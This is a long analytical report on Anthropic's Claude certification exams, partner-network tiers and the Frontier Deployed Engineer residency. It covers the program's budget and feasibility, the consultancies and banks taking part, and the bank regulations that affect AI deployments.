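Pearson, the education company, took over the exams on 30 June. It checks candidates' identities and supervises them online or at a test centre. Candidates have two hours to answer multiple-choice questions, some of which describe a scenario and have several right answers. Anthropic bans notes and AI assistants, including Claude. The ban makes sense if the exam is meant to measure what candidates know, although they would probably have Claude open all day at work.

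The pass mark is still 720 on a scale from 100 to 1,000. Scaled scores adjust for small differences in difficulty between versions of an exam, so a 720 doesn't mean 72 percent of the questions were answered correctly. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many correct answers are needed to pass.

Candidates can now take each exam up to four times in 12 months, with waits of 14, 30 and 90 days between attempts. With that many attempts, most persistent candidates can pass even a hard exam. If the attempts are independent, someone with a 40 percent chance of passing each time has an 87 percent chance of passing within four attempts, even if they learn nothing in between.

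A certification lasts 12 months. Renewing it on time is free and takes only an unsupervised test, which a candidate could have Claude answer. A renewed certification will therefore be weaker evidence of skill than a new one. The first renewals should come in March 2027.

The digital badge for the harder architect exam, Anthropic's *Claude Certified Architect*, describes its holders as able to "design and lead enterprise-scale Claude deployments". A more basic limit of multiple-choice exams is that they can test whether someone knows how to design a deployment, but hardly whether they can lead one. At the invented insurer, for example, the engineer found the misrouted injury claims by sorting the agent's errors by type. An exam could describe the agent's results and offer "sort the errors by type" as one of four answers. Many candidates would pick it, including some who would never have thought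 of it at work.

### Counting people and counting certifications

Anthropic's totals have grown very quickly, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| 2026 | Certified people | Certifications issued | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | More than 10,000 | Not given | Not given |
| July | More than 36,000 | Not given | More than 1,300 |
| August | About 75,000 | About 85,000 | Nearly 2,000 |
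| October | Not given | More than 175,000 | 46,000 |

One person can hold several certifications, so it would be wrong to say that the number of certified people rose from 10,000 to 175,000. In August, certified people held an average of about 1.13 certifications each. If that ratio was the same in October, the 175,000 certifications belonged to about 154,000 people. The true number may be lower, because people with one certification had more time to take a second exam.

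The number of companies may have jumped because they were counted differently. Corfield told CRN in August that about 42,000 companies had registered as members of the partner network, so the 46,000 may be the network's membership in October. If so, many of those companies might have no certified staff.

Two deadlines probably helped push up the numbers over the summer. Partners in the top tier could take every exam for free until 31 August, and Anthropic was due to review all partners' tiers on 1 October. Some of the growth therefore reflects Anthropic's incentives and is weak evidence of how many people clients need.

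### What a partner's tier means

Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) sets out the requirements for firms in each of three tiers. Select, the lowest, requires 10 certified people, two customers with Claude in production and one public customer story. Preferred requires 100 certified people, 15 such customers and three stories. Global Premier, the highest, requires 1,000 certified people, 100 customers across at least three regions, 15 public endorsements and a joint business plan with Anthropic.

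A certified person counts only if they have used Claude in the past 90 days and their certification is still current. This stops a firm from counting people who passed an exam and then never used Claude, though opening it once every 90 days would presumably be enough.

Anthropic checks these numbers every quarter but lowers a firm's tier only on 31 December, after 90 days' notice. Certifications belong to the engineers, who keep them when they change jobs. A firm that lost half its certified staff in January could therefore keep its tier for most of the year.

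The requirements are the same for a ten-person firm as for a global consultancy, which Anthropic presents as fair. A ten-person firm needs all ten people certified to reach the lowest tier and can never reach the top one, however good its engineers are. For a consultancy with 300,000 employees, 1,000 certified people is a third of one percent of the staff. Karl Kadon, who runs Anthropic's work with partners, told CRN that the difference between tiers isn't necessarily proficiency, and mentioned a firm's reach and its ability to invest alongside Anthropic. A Global Premier firm therefore may not have the best engineer for a client's difficult project.

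### Whether counting heads lowers standards

A firm that needs 1,000 certified people has a reason to certify them as cheaply as possible. Anthropic's rules don't appear to give the harder exams more weight than the Associate exam, which covers everyday use of Claude and costs $49.50 after the discount for tiered partners. A firm could put 1,000 people through it for $49,500, about what an engineer on $200,000 a year earns in three months. The staff time would cost more than the exam fees, but the firm would still be much closer to the top tier than if it had spent the money training one very good engineer.

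Anthropic has a similar temptation, because much harder exams would mean fewer qualifying partners and smaller totals to announce. There's no direct evidence that it has lowered the standard, and the pass mark has stayed at 720. But it now allows four attempts instead of one, and it has added an exam for people who don't build anything.

The other requirements offer some protection, since a firm can't get 100 customers into production by sending more people to exams. Kadon said he didn't want to reward "inputs or bean counting", and the customer requirement fits that aim better than the number of certified staff does. The endorsements are weaker evidence, because a firm with 100 customers needs only 15 of them to endorse it publicly, even if the other 85 are unhappy.

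Corfield's answer to such worries, as he told Millward, is that Anthropic was making the exams "tricky to pass" because it wanted the bar to be very high. He may be right, but a pass rate would be better evidence, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published one. The 175,000 certifications don't show how hard the exams are, because we don't know how many people failed.

An exam can also be hard for the wrong reasons. If it asked for the exact names of obscure settings, many good engineers would fail and some bad ones with good memories would pass. Difficulty matters less than whether people who score well go on to do better work. Anthropic could check this, because it has the exam scores and knows which firms have got customers into production.

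### Whether the badge counts towards a tier

The badge doesn't seem to count towards a tier so far. Under the June rules, Anthropic counts people who passed one of its exams for partners, and residents earn the badge differently. *Anthropic names Gorilla Logic as Claude services partner* (Sugue, 2026), published nearly three weeks after the Academy's launch, reports that the engineering firm reached the Select tier. It lists the requirements as certified practitioners, customers in production and public results, and doesn't mention the badge. Nobody holds one yet, so Anthropic may not have needed to decide whether it counts.

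Anthropic could easily change the rules. In March, the guide for the first architect exam stated that passing would not affect the standing of a candidate's firm, but by summer certifications were one of the three factors that determined it.

If Anthropic starts counting badges toward a firm's tier, it will have to decide how much each one is worth. A badge takes four days and 12 weeks, so if it counted the same as a two-hour exam, no firm would pursue one to help its tier. If it counted as much as 20 exams, firms would want as many as possible, and Anthropic would face the same pressure to make the final assessment easy. It might be wiser to leave the badge out of the tiers.

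Customer companies such as Morgan Stanley have no partner tier to maintain. Under the July rules, their engineers couldn't take the exams, which were open only to partners. The badge may therefore be the first serious Claude credential a bank's own engineer can earn.

### Microsoft's badge and older IT certifications

Microsoft has a similarly named badge, the Frontier Transformation Engineer. *Earn the badge built for Frontier AI leaders* (JillArmourMicrosoft, 2026) promoted it on Microsoft's partner forum on 2 September, a month before Anthropic's launch.

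To earn the badge, an engineer has to pass three certification exams and six course tests. The exams cover the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, building agents with Microsoft's cloud service Azure, and designing business systems that use agents. Each course test has a pass mark of 80 percent. Microsoft's *Frontier Transformation Engineer* puts the whole path at about 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks, but most of the preparation is optional, so someone who already knows the material could skip most of the courses and take the nine tests.

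Microsoft calls this an "elite credential", but people earn it by passing exams and don't have to complete a real project. Some of the courses include practical exercises, and the exams may well be demanding. Anthropic's badge would be better evidence that someone can deploy a system if its assessors look at the resident's project. Microsoft's has the advantage that employers can already see exactly what the holder passed. It also counts towards a specialization, a form of recognition for Microsoft's partners, so they have the same reason to collect badges as Anthropic's partners have to collect certifications.

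Employers have long hired people with certifications from Cisco, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, but these people's pay may be a poor guide to what the new credentials are worth. Certified engineers could earn more simply because ambitious people are more likely both to take exams and to ask for a raise. It would be fairer to compare people who barely passed with people who barely failed. With a pass mark of 720, someone who scores 720 probably knows about as much as someone who scores 710, so if the first earns noticeably more, employers are paying for the certificate rather than the knowledge.

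Even that comparison would be about pay, and employers care more about whether certified engineers do better work. To find out, researchers would have to follow the projects of certified and uncertified engineers with similar experience. That comparison would be difficult because deployment depends so much on the employer. A certified engineer whose company won't release the data may look worse than an uncertified one whose company will.

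IT certifications also vary widely. Candidates for Cisco's expert-level certification, the CCIE, spend eight hours in a lab building and repairing networks. That lab test is much closer to the graded practical on day four of Anthropic's course than to a multiple-choice exam, which an employer can reasonably give less weight.

### What is known about the final assessment

Anthropic had been thinking about a credential for forward deployed engineers since at least the spring. The guide to the first architect exam mentioned an upcoming "Black Belt" certification for them, with details still undecided, and said that people who passed the exam might be among the first to get it. In June, Elaina Shekhter of the services firm EPAM told CRN that the firm expected to have 200 "black belts" by the end of the year. The Black Belt probably became the Frontier Deployed Engineer badge, though Anthropic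 doesn't appear to have confirmed this. If they are the same credential, EPAM will have to wait until at least 2027 for its black belts.

The final assessment was still unfinished in mid-October, when Shambhavi said it would start from what a good Frontier Deployed Engineer looks like and would cover communication, problem solving and coding, according to IT之家. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published more detail since then, such as who marks the assessment or whether the employer has a say.

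Anthropic can reasonably start the program before the final test is ready, because it can watch the first residents and learn which mistakes matter. But the date on a badge could be important, since the first people to earn one may face a different assessment from those who come a year later.

The three qualities Shambhavi named all describe the engineer, and none shows whether the system works. An engineer could explain a project well, solve hard problems and write good code, and still deliver something that the staff stop using after a month. Asking residents to find a few serious mistakes in a program would probably reveal more about their coding than asking them to write a program.

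The assessors will also have trouble seeing the work. If a bank won't show them its data, they may have to rely on what the bank and the resident tell them. The bank chose the resident and presumably wants that person to pass. The assessors could ask for evidence that a good project produces anyway, such as test results, errors sorted by type, and the security team's objections with the resident's answers. All of that would be hard to invent consistently. A short conversation with someone who uses the system every day would also help.

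As in the day-four practical, a good result might owe a lot to Claude, and this time also to colleagues and Anthropic's engineers. The assessors could ask residents which suggestions they rejected and why, which someone who just followed advice would struggle to answer.

### Two hard cases

If Anthropic requires a system in production, getting the badge would depend partly on the engineer's employer. Suppose a resident at a bank chooses a good problem, builds a careful agent and tests it well, but the security review takes five months. Another resident, at a small consultancy, builds something mediocre that goes into production in week six because nobody reviews it properly. Only the worse engineer would get the badge, so clients would learn little from someone not having one.

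But dropping the requirement would let some residents earn the badge without ever taking a system into production. A reasonable compromise would be to judge residents on what they controlled, including how well they prepared for the security review, and to record separately whether the system reached production. The digital badges for Anthropic's exams already include a description of what the holder can do, so a line about the project would be easy to add. Clients who need someone with production experience could then ask for it.

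The other case, which nearly every engineer will face, is a badge earned with a model Anthropic has since replaced. *Claude Code's Next Era*, from the AI engineering podcast Latent.Space (2026), lists releases of Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in August. Anthropic had also released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 by the end of September. At that rate, most residents will see a new model before their 12 weeks are over.

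Some of what they learn will go out of date quickly, such as how to word an instruction so that a particular model follows it. Other skills, such as testing a model, should last much longer. At the invented insurer, a newer model might sort injury claims so well that a person no longer has to read every one. An engineer who kept the test claims could find out in an afternoon by running them through the new model, while one who had learned only the old model's habits would have to guess. So a new model is a poor reason to cancel a badge if the assessment tested the lasting skills.

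A badge from early 2027 shouldn't count for as much in 2030, particularly if its holder has deployed nothing since. Anthropic's certifications expire after 12 months, but the company doesn't appear to have set an expiry date for the badge. Corfield told Millward that becoming a Frontier Deployed Engineer "isn't one and done", which suggests some kind of renewal. An unsupervised online test, like the one for the certifications, would be a poor way to renew a credential based on real work. Evidence of a second project would be better, preferably one the engineer led without Anthropic's help.

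## Whether $100 million can train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027

The $100 million is probably enough to train 10,000 engineers, as long as each resident gets no more than about an hour a week of an Anthropic engineer's time. The end-of-2027 deadline looks harder to meet. How hard depends on whether "train" means finishing the four-day course, finishing the 12 weeks or earning the badge.

### What counts as trained

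Anthropic says it aims to "train 10,000 Frontier Deployed Engineers", which suggests that only engineers who earn the badge count, because nobody has that title without it. Millward described the goal as training 10,000 engineers through a 12-week residency, so an engineer who completed the project and then failed the assessment might still count. Kanchwala and Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic invests $100m to train AI engineers*, both wrote that the company aims to "certify" 10,000. Kitson's article is weak evidence on exact wording, however, because it also states that the trainees would come through the Claude Partner Network, although Morgan Stanley and Novo Nordisk are customer companies.

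None of these sources suggests that the four days alone would be enough. But engineers who pass the practical already get the title Claude FDE Resident, so Anthropic could count them toward the 10,000 if it were behind schedule.

| What counts as trained | Last possible course start | Engineers starting each week |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the four-day course | 27 December 2027 | About 155 |
| Finishing the 12 weeks | 4 October 2027 | About 190 |
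| Earning the badge, if four in five pass | 4 October 2027 | About 240 |

An engineer who starts the course on Monday 4 October 2027 would finish the project on 31 December. That leaves about 52 weeks of intake from the launch, so about 190 engineers would have to start each week to reach 10,000 if everyone passes. If one in five fails the final assessment, 12,500 would have to start, or about 240 a week.

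Even 240 starters a week may be too few, because engineers can also drop out earlier. Suppose that one in ten fails the practical, one in ten of the rest has their project cancelled in a budget cut, and four in five of those who remain pass the final assessment. Only 65 of every 100 starters would then earn a badge, and Anthropic would need nearly 300 starters a week. Assessors also need time to mark the work, so engineers would probably have to start no later than September.

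### How many courses and mentors Anthropic needs

Assuming 30 people per cohort, the academy would need to start six to eight cohorts every week for a year to enroll 190 to 240 people a week. The early cohorts are in three cities. Starting one cohort a week in each city would enroll only 90 people a week, or about 4,700 over the year.

Larger classes would help, and Basecamp, Anthropic's shorter course, may have had them. *Partner Basecamp · Cohort 7*, an unsigned page of participant feedback whose origin is unclear, records 65 people at a San Francisco course in May 2026. Similar pages for *Partner Basecamp · Cohort 6* and *Partner Basecamp · Cohort 8* show 39 and 48 respondents. If each class had 65 people and one course began every week in each of the three cities, 195 people could start each week. But classes that large would be hard to reconcile with the small groups described in Chinese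 reporting on the residency.

The same pages are weak evidence that Anthropic can run courses at this pace. If it numbered the cohorts in order and they averaged about 50 people, roughly 400 people had taken Basecamp by late May. About 4,000 had completed it by the October launch, or around 190 more a week in between. This is a rough inference from unsigned pages, but it makes the classroom part of the target look achievable.

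Basecamp is a much smaller undertaking, though. Anthropic's *Partner Basecamp* describes two days of teaching and about two and a half hours of preparation, after which participants should be ready to give a demonstration and talk to a customer. Its 4,000 graduates received about 8,000 days of teaching in total. If 12,500 engineers start the residency, they will need 50,000 days of teaching, followed by mentoring.

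Mentoring is harder to expand than teaching. With 240 people starting each week, nearly 2,900 residents would be working on projects at any one time. If each had an hour a week with an Anthropic engineer, and an engineer could mentor for 30 hours a week, the program would need almost 100 full-time engineers, whom Anthropic could otherwise send to its own customers. If residents instead met in cohorts of 30 for an hour a week, a handful of engineers could run the sessions, which would number fewer than 100 a week, but each resident would get little individual attention.

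Anthropic is also unlikely to start at full speed. For Claude Corps, its program for charities, it planned a first cohort of 100 fellows and left the other 900 for two cohorts in 2027. The Academy could sensibly do the same, but a slow start would make the later months much busier. If 500 engineers start by the end of 2026, about 300 more, or ten cohorts of 30, will need to start each week from January to early October 2027 for 10,000 to earn the badge, again assuming that four in five pass.

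Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any enrolment figures by early December. IT之家 reported on 13 October that the first classes had started, but didn't say how many engineers were in them. The first badges will give a better measure of progress. At an even pace toward 10,000, about 2,500 engineers would earn one by the end of March 2027. If only a few hundred had done so by then, the end-of-2027 target would look very ambitious, though it wouldn't mean that the program had failed.

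### What $10,000 per engineer buys

Anthropic can spend $10,000 on each trainee only if everyone passes. If one in five fails, it has to enroll 12,500 people to get 10,000 engineers, which leaves $8,000 per trainee.

Prices for other Claude courses give a rough idea of what four days of teaching might cost. Stanford University IT charges $325 for a three-hour live online class, or about $3,500 for 32 hours at the same rate. One training vendor charges $3,000 for its *Foundation Level Course*, which is two six-hour days online, or $8,000 for 32 hours. If Anthropic spent that much, the four days would use up the whole budget. It should be able to spend less, because the vendor's price presumably includes marketing and a profit, but it also has to pay for rooms.

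A budget that adds up the separate costs is more useful, although it depends on several guesses. The largest is the cost of an Anthropic engineer. As a rough guide, Anthropic offers $350,000 to $500,000 a year on its separate AI safety residency, or about $1,600 to $2,300 a day over 220 working days. The budget below assumes $2,500 per eight-hour day, to allow something for benefits.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per starter |
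|---|---|---|
| Selection | Two one-hour interviews for each place | $625 |
| Teaching | Three instructors for five days, including preparation, for 30 people | $1,250 |
| Rooms and meals | $200 a day for four days | $800 |
| Claude usage on the course | A fixed allowance | $500 |
| Mentoring | One hour a week for 12 weeks | $3,750 |
| Final assessment | Four hours of an assessor's time | $1,250 |
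| Total | | $8,175 |

For 12,500 starters, this comes to about $102 million. That is close to Anthropic's $100 million commitment only by coincidence, and changing the mentoring assumption alone changes the total considerably. If mentors meet only whole cohorts for an hour a week, the total falls to about $57 million. If they give each resident two hours a week, it rises to nearly $150 million. So the money is enough for a program with modest mentoring, but probably not for one in which an experienced engineer follows each project closely.

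Some of these guesses may be too high. The licensed instructors probably cost less than Anthropic's engineers, and an engineer who fails the practical needs no mentor. But the budget leaves out the cost of designing the course, replacing its exercises as new models appear and employing the staff who run it.

The Claude allowance is one of the smaller uncertainties. CRN reported that in late August an index of prices for proprietary AI models stood at $2.34 per million tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure usage. At that price, $500 buys more than 200 million tokens. Claude's most powerful models could cost much more than the average, but an engineer would still have plenty for four days.

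Anthropic could also count Claude usage at the price customers pay, in which case the program would cost it less than $100 million. It doesn't appear to have said how it values that usage. If employers paid $3,000 per place, for example, 12,500 starters would bring in another $37.5 million, which would pay for much more mentoring.

### What employers probably pay

The largest cost of the residency is probably the residents' salaries, which their employers pay, not Anthropic. An engineer on $200,000 a year earns about $49,000 over the four days and 12 weeks. For 12,500 engineers, that would be more than $600 million, about six times Anthropic's commitment.

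This overstates what the training costs employers, because residents spend most of the time on a project their employer wants anyway. If the invented insurer had already planned to build its claims agent, the extra cost would be the engineer's pay for the four days and for any time spent with mentors and assessors. If the insurer chose the project only to get a place in the program, much more of the salary would count as a cost.

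Employers probably pay for travel too. An engineer from Commonwealth Bank of Australia has to fly to San Francisco, New York or London unless Anthropic opens a course nearer, and the flight and hotel could easily cost more than the teaching. The employer presumably also pays for the Claude usage of the system the resident builds, since the system will run in the employer's business, which is another reason to leave that usage out of Anthropic's training budget.

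More than half of Claude Corps' budget of $150,000 per fellow goes to a year's salary of $85,000. The NonProfit Times' *Anthropic Launches ‘Claude Corps’ With $150M Pledge* reports that each host organisation also gets a $10,000 grant, or about $4,000 per fellow if there are 400 hosts. If benefits cost 30 percent of salary, about $35,000 per fellow is left for training, mentors, Claude usage and running the program.

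That is still more than three times the Academy's $10,000, but fellows get five hours of training a week for a year. Even if all the remaining money went on that training, it would come to about $140 an hour. The residency's $8,000 per starter would pay for 32 hours of class and perhaps 12 of mentoring, at about $180 an hour. So the Academy isn't obviously cheaper per hour of teaching. It gives senior engineers fewer hours, whereas Claude Corps takes people with less than two years of full-time work experience, who need more help.

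### Whether 10,000 is a small number

Corfield defends the target as deliberately small. He complained to Millward that rivals, whom he didn't name, announce "1 million of these and 5 billion of those" without making clear what they are actually doing. He wants clients to trust anyone who holds the title, and argued that a program taught in cohorts can change as the technology does.

Ten thousand is small compared with most AI training. CRN reported that more than 400,000 people completed free training through Anthropic's partner academy in roughly the first half of 2026, and Anthropic says Accenture is training 30,000 people on Claude. Neither figure is evidence that anyone can lead a deployment, so Corfield's complaint about large numbers is fair, but it also applies to some of Anthropic's own numbers.

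But 10,000 is a large number for a program in which each person leads a real project with an expert's help. It is two and a half times the number who have taken Basecamp, and the academy requires twice as many days in class, followed by 12 weeks of work. If quality were the only goal, Anthropic would more likely have begun with a few hundred engineers, checked whether their systems were still in use six months later, and then decided how many more to train. Instead, it announced the total before it had finished the final assessment.

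A public target with a deadline also gives Anthropic an incentive to favor volume. If in May 2027 it were on course to award only 7,000 badges by the end of the year, it could accept weaker nominees, enlarge the classes, replace individual mentoring with group sessions or make the final assessment easier. Each change would bring the total closer to 10,000 but make the badge worth less, and clients would have trouble noticing.

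Of the 65 Basecamp participants on the San Francisco page, 53 thought the technical depth was about right, but 13 of the 59 who said whether they would recommend the course gave it six or less out of ten. Several of them complained that the exercises were mostly built already or didn't work, and one wrote that the facilitators' main answer was "ask Claude". Only 21 of the 65 were engineers, so some of the complaints may come from teaching very different people together. The residency's selection should prevent that. Faulty exercises and instructors with too little support are a bigger risk when eight new cohorts start each week.

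Anthropic has a reason to resist these temptations, because a badge that clients stop trusting would be of little use to it. Missing the target would probably do less damage than meeting it with engineers who can't do the job. If Anthropic published how many engineers started and how many failed, alongside how many earned badges, it would be much harder to lower the standard unnoticed in order to reach 10,000.

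## The employers in the first cohorts

Anthropic named eight employers at the launch. Five of them, Accenture, Bain, Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey, will sell the trained engineers' skills to clients. The other three, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Morgan Stanley and Novo Nordisk, will use those skills in their own businesses.

Anthropic's list doesn't include how many engineers each employer sent. The eight employers probably can't fill the Academy by themselves, because they would have to send an average of 1,250 engineers each to reach 10,000. EPAM is heading for more than 10,000 certified system designers but expects only 250 of them to be specialised forward deployed engineers, according to Anthropic. If employers sent an average of 250 engineers each, Anthropic would need 40 employers.

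### What a consultancy wants and what a bank wants

A consultancy wants skills it can sell to many clients. An engineer who learns to get an AI claims agent through one insurer's security review can do the same for the next insurer. A customer company will use those skills only in its own business, where its engineer already knows the data and the people.

The badge is also worth more to a consultancy than to a company like Morgan Stanley. Clients can't watch a consultancy's engineers work before signing a contract, so they have to rely on credentials and references. Morgan Stanley's managers can see whether their own engineer's system works, so the training is probably worth more to them than the title.

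The two kinds of engineer also have different reasons to do the handover well. A consultant leaves when the contract ends, and if the system then breaks, the client may have to pay the firm to come back. Colleagues will call an engineer who works at a bank when the agent goes wrong, which is a good reason for that engineer to write clear instructions. But it is also tempting to skip them, because the engineer will still be there to answer questions.

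A customer company takes a bigger risk on each person it trains than Accenture does. If a Frontier Deployed Engineer resigns from Accenture, the firm can replace them with another, but a bank that trained only one might lose the only employee who knows how to test an agent. The badge would also make that engineer easier for rivals to find. Sending two engineers from the same department would cost more but be much safer.

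Both groups feel some pressure to act quickly. The Anthropic executives who run the program said that customers see competitors taking market share, according to IT之家. Kanchwala cites figures from Draup, a labour-market data company, showing that five major consulting firms had 1,404 openings for forward deployed engineers in the year to May, while their total job postings fell by about 24 percent. Some of those openings may be old jobs with a new title.

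Corfield told Millward that he wants "a common set of standards" for customers and partners. If he gets it, customers could become more demanding clients. A bank with its own Frontier Deployed Engineer can ask a consultancy how many injury claims its agent misrouted, and will recognize an evasive answer. It might also need the consultancy for fewer projects. Partners that support the Academy are therefore helping to train some of their clients to manage without them, although they probably have enough work for now that this doesn't worry them.

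### Accenture

Of the five consultancies, Accenture has the most detailed public record of working with Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group on 9 December 2025. A "business group" is Accenture's term for a practice devoted to one important supplier, with its own staff and sales plans. The two companies planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude and to offer Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers.

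They also planned services for industries with strict rules, such as banking, health care and government. These would help banks and insurers automate compliance work and help drug researchers write experimental protocols. Clients would be able to try Claude at Accenture's Innovation Hubs, where a failed experiment can't damage real systems or expose real data.

The 30,000 include forward deployed engineers, whom Accenture calls "reinvention deployed engineers", but the announcement has no separate figure for them. The announcement promised clients "a ready-made bench of Claude experts". Ten months later, Shambhavi told Millward that Anthropic was trying to "build the bench" of Frontier Deployed Engineers at customers and partners, including Accenture. The first experts may have been less ready than the announcement implied, or ready for simpler work.

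In July 2026 Accenture pledged to have 50,000 certified people. Many of the 30,000 people it trained on Claude will presumably take the exams, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. The pledge covers "foundational, technical, and specialized tracks", so it could include consultants who passed only the exam for everyday users. Accenture had about 799,000 employees in September, so the pledge covers about 6 percent of its staff. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a deadline or the number who had already passed.

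CIO Dive reports that Accenture had already sent engineers to Anthropic as part of the December deal, so the residency may partly formalise something the two companies were already doing. Ramalingam said in a statement that the early access program would "deepen our engineers' Claude expertise". This suggests he expects the course to improve people who already know Claude, which fits Anthropic's selection rules.

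Accenture is making similar deals with Anthropic's competitors. A week before the Claude deal, it announced one with OpenAI to train hundreds of thousands of IT workers on ChatGPT Enterprise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). In 2026, it started a forward deployed engineering practice with Microsoft and agreed with OpenAI to place such engineers in its government business.

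Accenture's arrangement with Google most resembles the Academy. In September 2026 Accenture set up a unit that aims to add 1,000 forward deployed engineers for Gemini Enterprise, the product through which Google sells AI agents to companies. Google Cloud will certify the engineers. The unit is part of Accenture's Google practice, which has nearly 50,000 trained people. Accenture also wants 20,000 people with Google Cloud certifications within a year.

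The Next Web's *Google and Accenture are putting 1,000 engineers inside client offices* counted the plan as the fifth such effort of the year, after those of Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic and the Indian IT firm TCS. Chetna Sehgal, who leads Accenture's Gemini unit, told the trade publication Channel Dive that companies need real value from AI "and they're stuck", according to CIO Dive. Accenture clients who bought Claude could have the same problem.

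The 1,000 engineers for Google are a useful guide to how many Accenture might want for Claude. The same number from the Academy would be a tenth of Anthropic's target. But much of what these engineers learn, such as joining records and setting permissions, works with any company's model, so Accenture could move some of them between Claude and Gemini as demand changed. The two totals might then include some of the same people.

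### Deloitte and Capgemini

Deloitte began earlier than Accenture. Anthropic's *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network* (2025) announced the rollout on 6 October 2025, along with plans for a Claude Center of Excellence, whose specialists would help other staff move trial systems into production. Anthropic called the rollout its largest deployment at any company so far. Two months later Amodei, its chief executive, called the Accenture rollout "our largest ever deployment", although it involved only tens of thousands of developers. He was probably talking about Claude Code alone.

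Neither description shows how much people use Claude. The 470,000 figure for Deloitte counts everyone with access, including anyone who has never opened it.

TechCentral.ie (2025) reported in October 2025, five months before Anthropic released its first exam, that Deloitte would train 15,000 employees towards a formal Claude certification. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Deloitte would certify 15,000 people. This is most likely the same pledge, so adding the two figures would count the same people twice.

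Deloitte also offers forward deployed engineers together with Google, and has made Gemini Enterprise available to more than 25,000 of its own professionals, with plans for 100,000 licences. It advertises for engineers to do much the same work on Palantir's software. A Deloitte engineer who goes through the residency will join a firm-wide pool of people who deploy several suppliers' products, and might not work on Claude for long.

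Capgemini is in the Global Premier tier, the highest in Anthropic's partner network. In *Advancing trusted enterprise AI with Anthropic*, it describes using Claude to redesign clients' operations, software development and customer service, and promises lower costs and faster work. The document reads like a sales page, and clients would learn more from figures from a few finished projects.

In July Capgemini pledged to certify 20,000 people. Ten weeks later Pajot played down certification counts and said that clients care about "knowing firsthand how to solve real-world problems". A firm might need certified staff to keep its tier even if its clients want something else. If Pajot is right about the clients, much of the work of certifying 20,000 people will help Capgemini's standing with Anthropic more than its projects. He expects the residency to help with the projects, because Capgemini's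 engineers will work alongside Anthropic's.

Capgemini (2026) had announced another new type of engineer in April, the "Outcome Deployed Engineer", who works on Gemini Enterprise at a new hub for Google Cloud. A client comparing consultancies may now meet reinvention deployed engineers, Outcome Deployed Engineers and Frontier Deployed Engineers. The client can learn little from these titles and would do better to ask what each engineer has put into production and whether it is still running.

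The July pledges from Accenture, Capgemini and Deloitte come to 85,000 people, more than eight times the Academy's target. Seven other large firms made pledges on the same day, bringing the total to about 200,000. Accenture, Capgemini and Deloitte set no dates, so it will be hard to show that they have broken their pledges. Some smaller firms did set dates, such as Ascendion, which plans to certify its 8,000 engineers before 2027. The pledges also matter less to a client than how many certified people will work on its project, which could be only a few.

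### Bain and McKinsey

Employers don't seem to need a large certification pledge to get a place in the first cohorts. Bain and McKinsey have places but are not on the July list of pledges. PwC pledged 30,000 certified people and KPMG 15,000, but Anthropic didn't name either among the first employers, though they could be among the "others".

McKinsey and Bain are best known for advising executives on strategy, and their consultants rarely write production code. The program accepts only senior engineers, but both firms do employ engineers. McKinsey bought QuantumBlack, a data analytics company, in 2015 and turned it into its AI division. Bain, which formed an alliance with OpenAI in February 2023, is another consultancy that works with more than one AI company.

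A strategy firm could gain more from a few such engineers than Accenture could. When the firm recommends that a client redesign its claims department around agents, the client needs someone to build them, and a firm with its own engineers can keep that work. The engineers could also stop a bad recommendation early, for example by pointing out that the client identifies people by customer number in one system and policy number in another.

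Each employer might send only a few engineers. If Bain wanted one Frontier Deployed Engineer on each of 20 large projects, it would need 20, and they could influence decisions worth far more than the systems they built. So the number an employer sends is a poor measure of how much the Academy matters to it.

### The two banks

Commonwealth Bank of Australia invested in Anthropic before it became an employer in the Academy. When Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial firms in July 2025, the bank's chief technology officer, Rodrigo Castillo, described its "strategic investment" in the company and said the bank hoped to use Claude for fraud prevention and customer service. The following month, the bank also announced a partnership with OpenAI. Because of the investment, any praise from the bank for the Academy comes from a company that has had a financial interest in Anthropic's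 success.

Morgan Stanley's best-known AI project also uses a competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-4. In September 2023 the bank gave its financial advisers an assistant built on the model, which finds answers in the bank's own research and procedures. When the Academy opened, the bank had several years' experience of providing staff with a language model. An engineer who worked on the assistant would meet Anthropic's requirement of experience with language models even without having used Claude.

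Anthropic requires each nominee to bring a named Claude project, so both banks must have had at least one planned by October 2026. The difficulty of the 12 weeks would depend heavily on whether that project was a fraud system for millions of customers or a tool that sorts internal emails, particularly because of the rules banks have to follow.

### What regulators require of a bank

American and Australian regulators make each bank responsible for checking the outside companies it relies on, including AI companies. They don't approve AI models one by one.

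In the United States, the relevant rule dates from 2001 and is called the Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards. It is part of the banking regulations, despite the word "guidelines". A bank has to investigate a service provider before choosing it, require it by contract to protect customer information, and monitor it afterwards where the risks justify that. A service provider is any company that gets access to customer information through the services it provides to the bank. So if an agent sends a customer's bank statement to Anthropic to be read, Anthropic is a service provider.

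In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Morgan Stanley's two American banks $60 million after such checks failed. The banks had closed two data centres, and the regulator found that they hadn't taken enough care in choosing and monitoring the company that disposed of equipment holding customer data. No AI was involved, but a reviewer who remembers the fine will probably ask an engineer hard questions about where Claude's copies of customer data go.

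Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, has an operational risk standard called CPS 230, which took effect on 1 July 2025. It sets stricter rules for providers that a bank needs for its critical operations or that expose it to serious risk. Before signing an important agreement with such a provider, the bank must assess whether the provider can keep delivering the service and the risks of depending on it. The bank must notify APRA within 20 business days of signing, or before signing if the work will be done abroad. It must also plan how it would keep operating if the provider failed.

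CPS 230 matters for decisions as well as data, because it treats a company that provides credit assessment to a bank as a material provider unless the bank can justify doing otherwise. Suppose an engineer at an Australian bank wants to build an agent to help with mortgages. A version that checks whether applicants have attached their payslips does clerical work. If a second version recommends which applicants should get a loan, the bank may have to treat the arrangement as credit assessment. The two might differ by only a few lines of code, but the second could need a contract review, a plan for days when Claude is unavailable and a notice to APRA.

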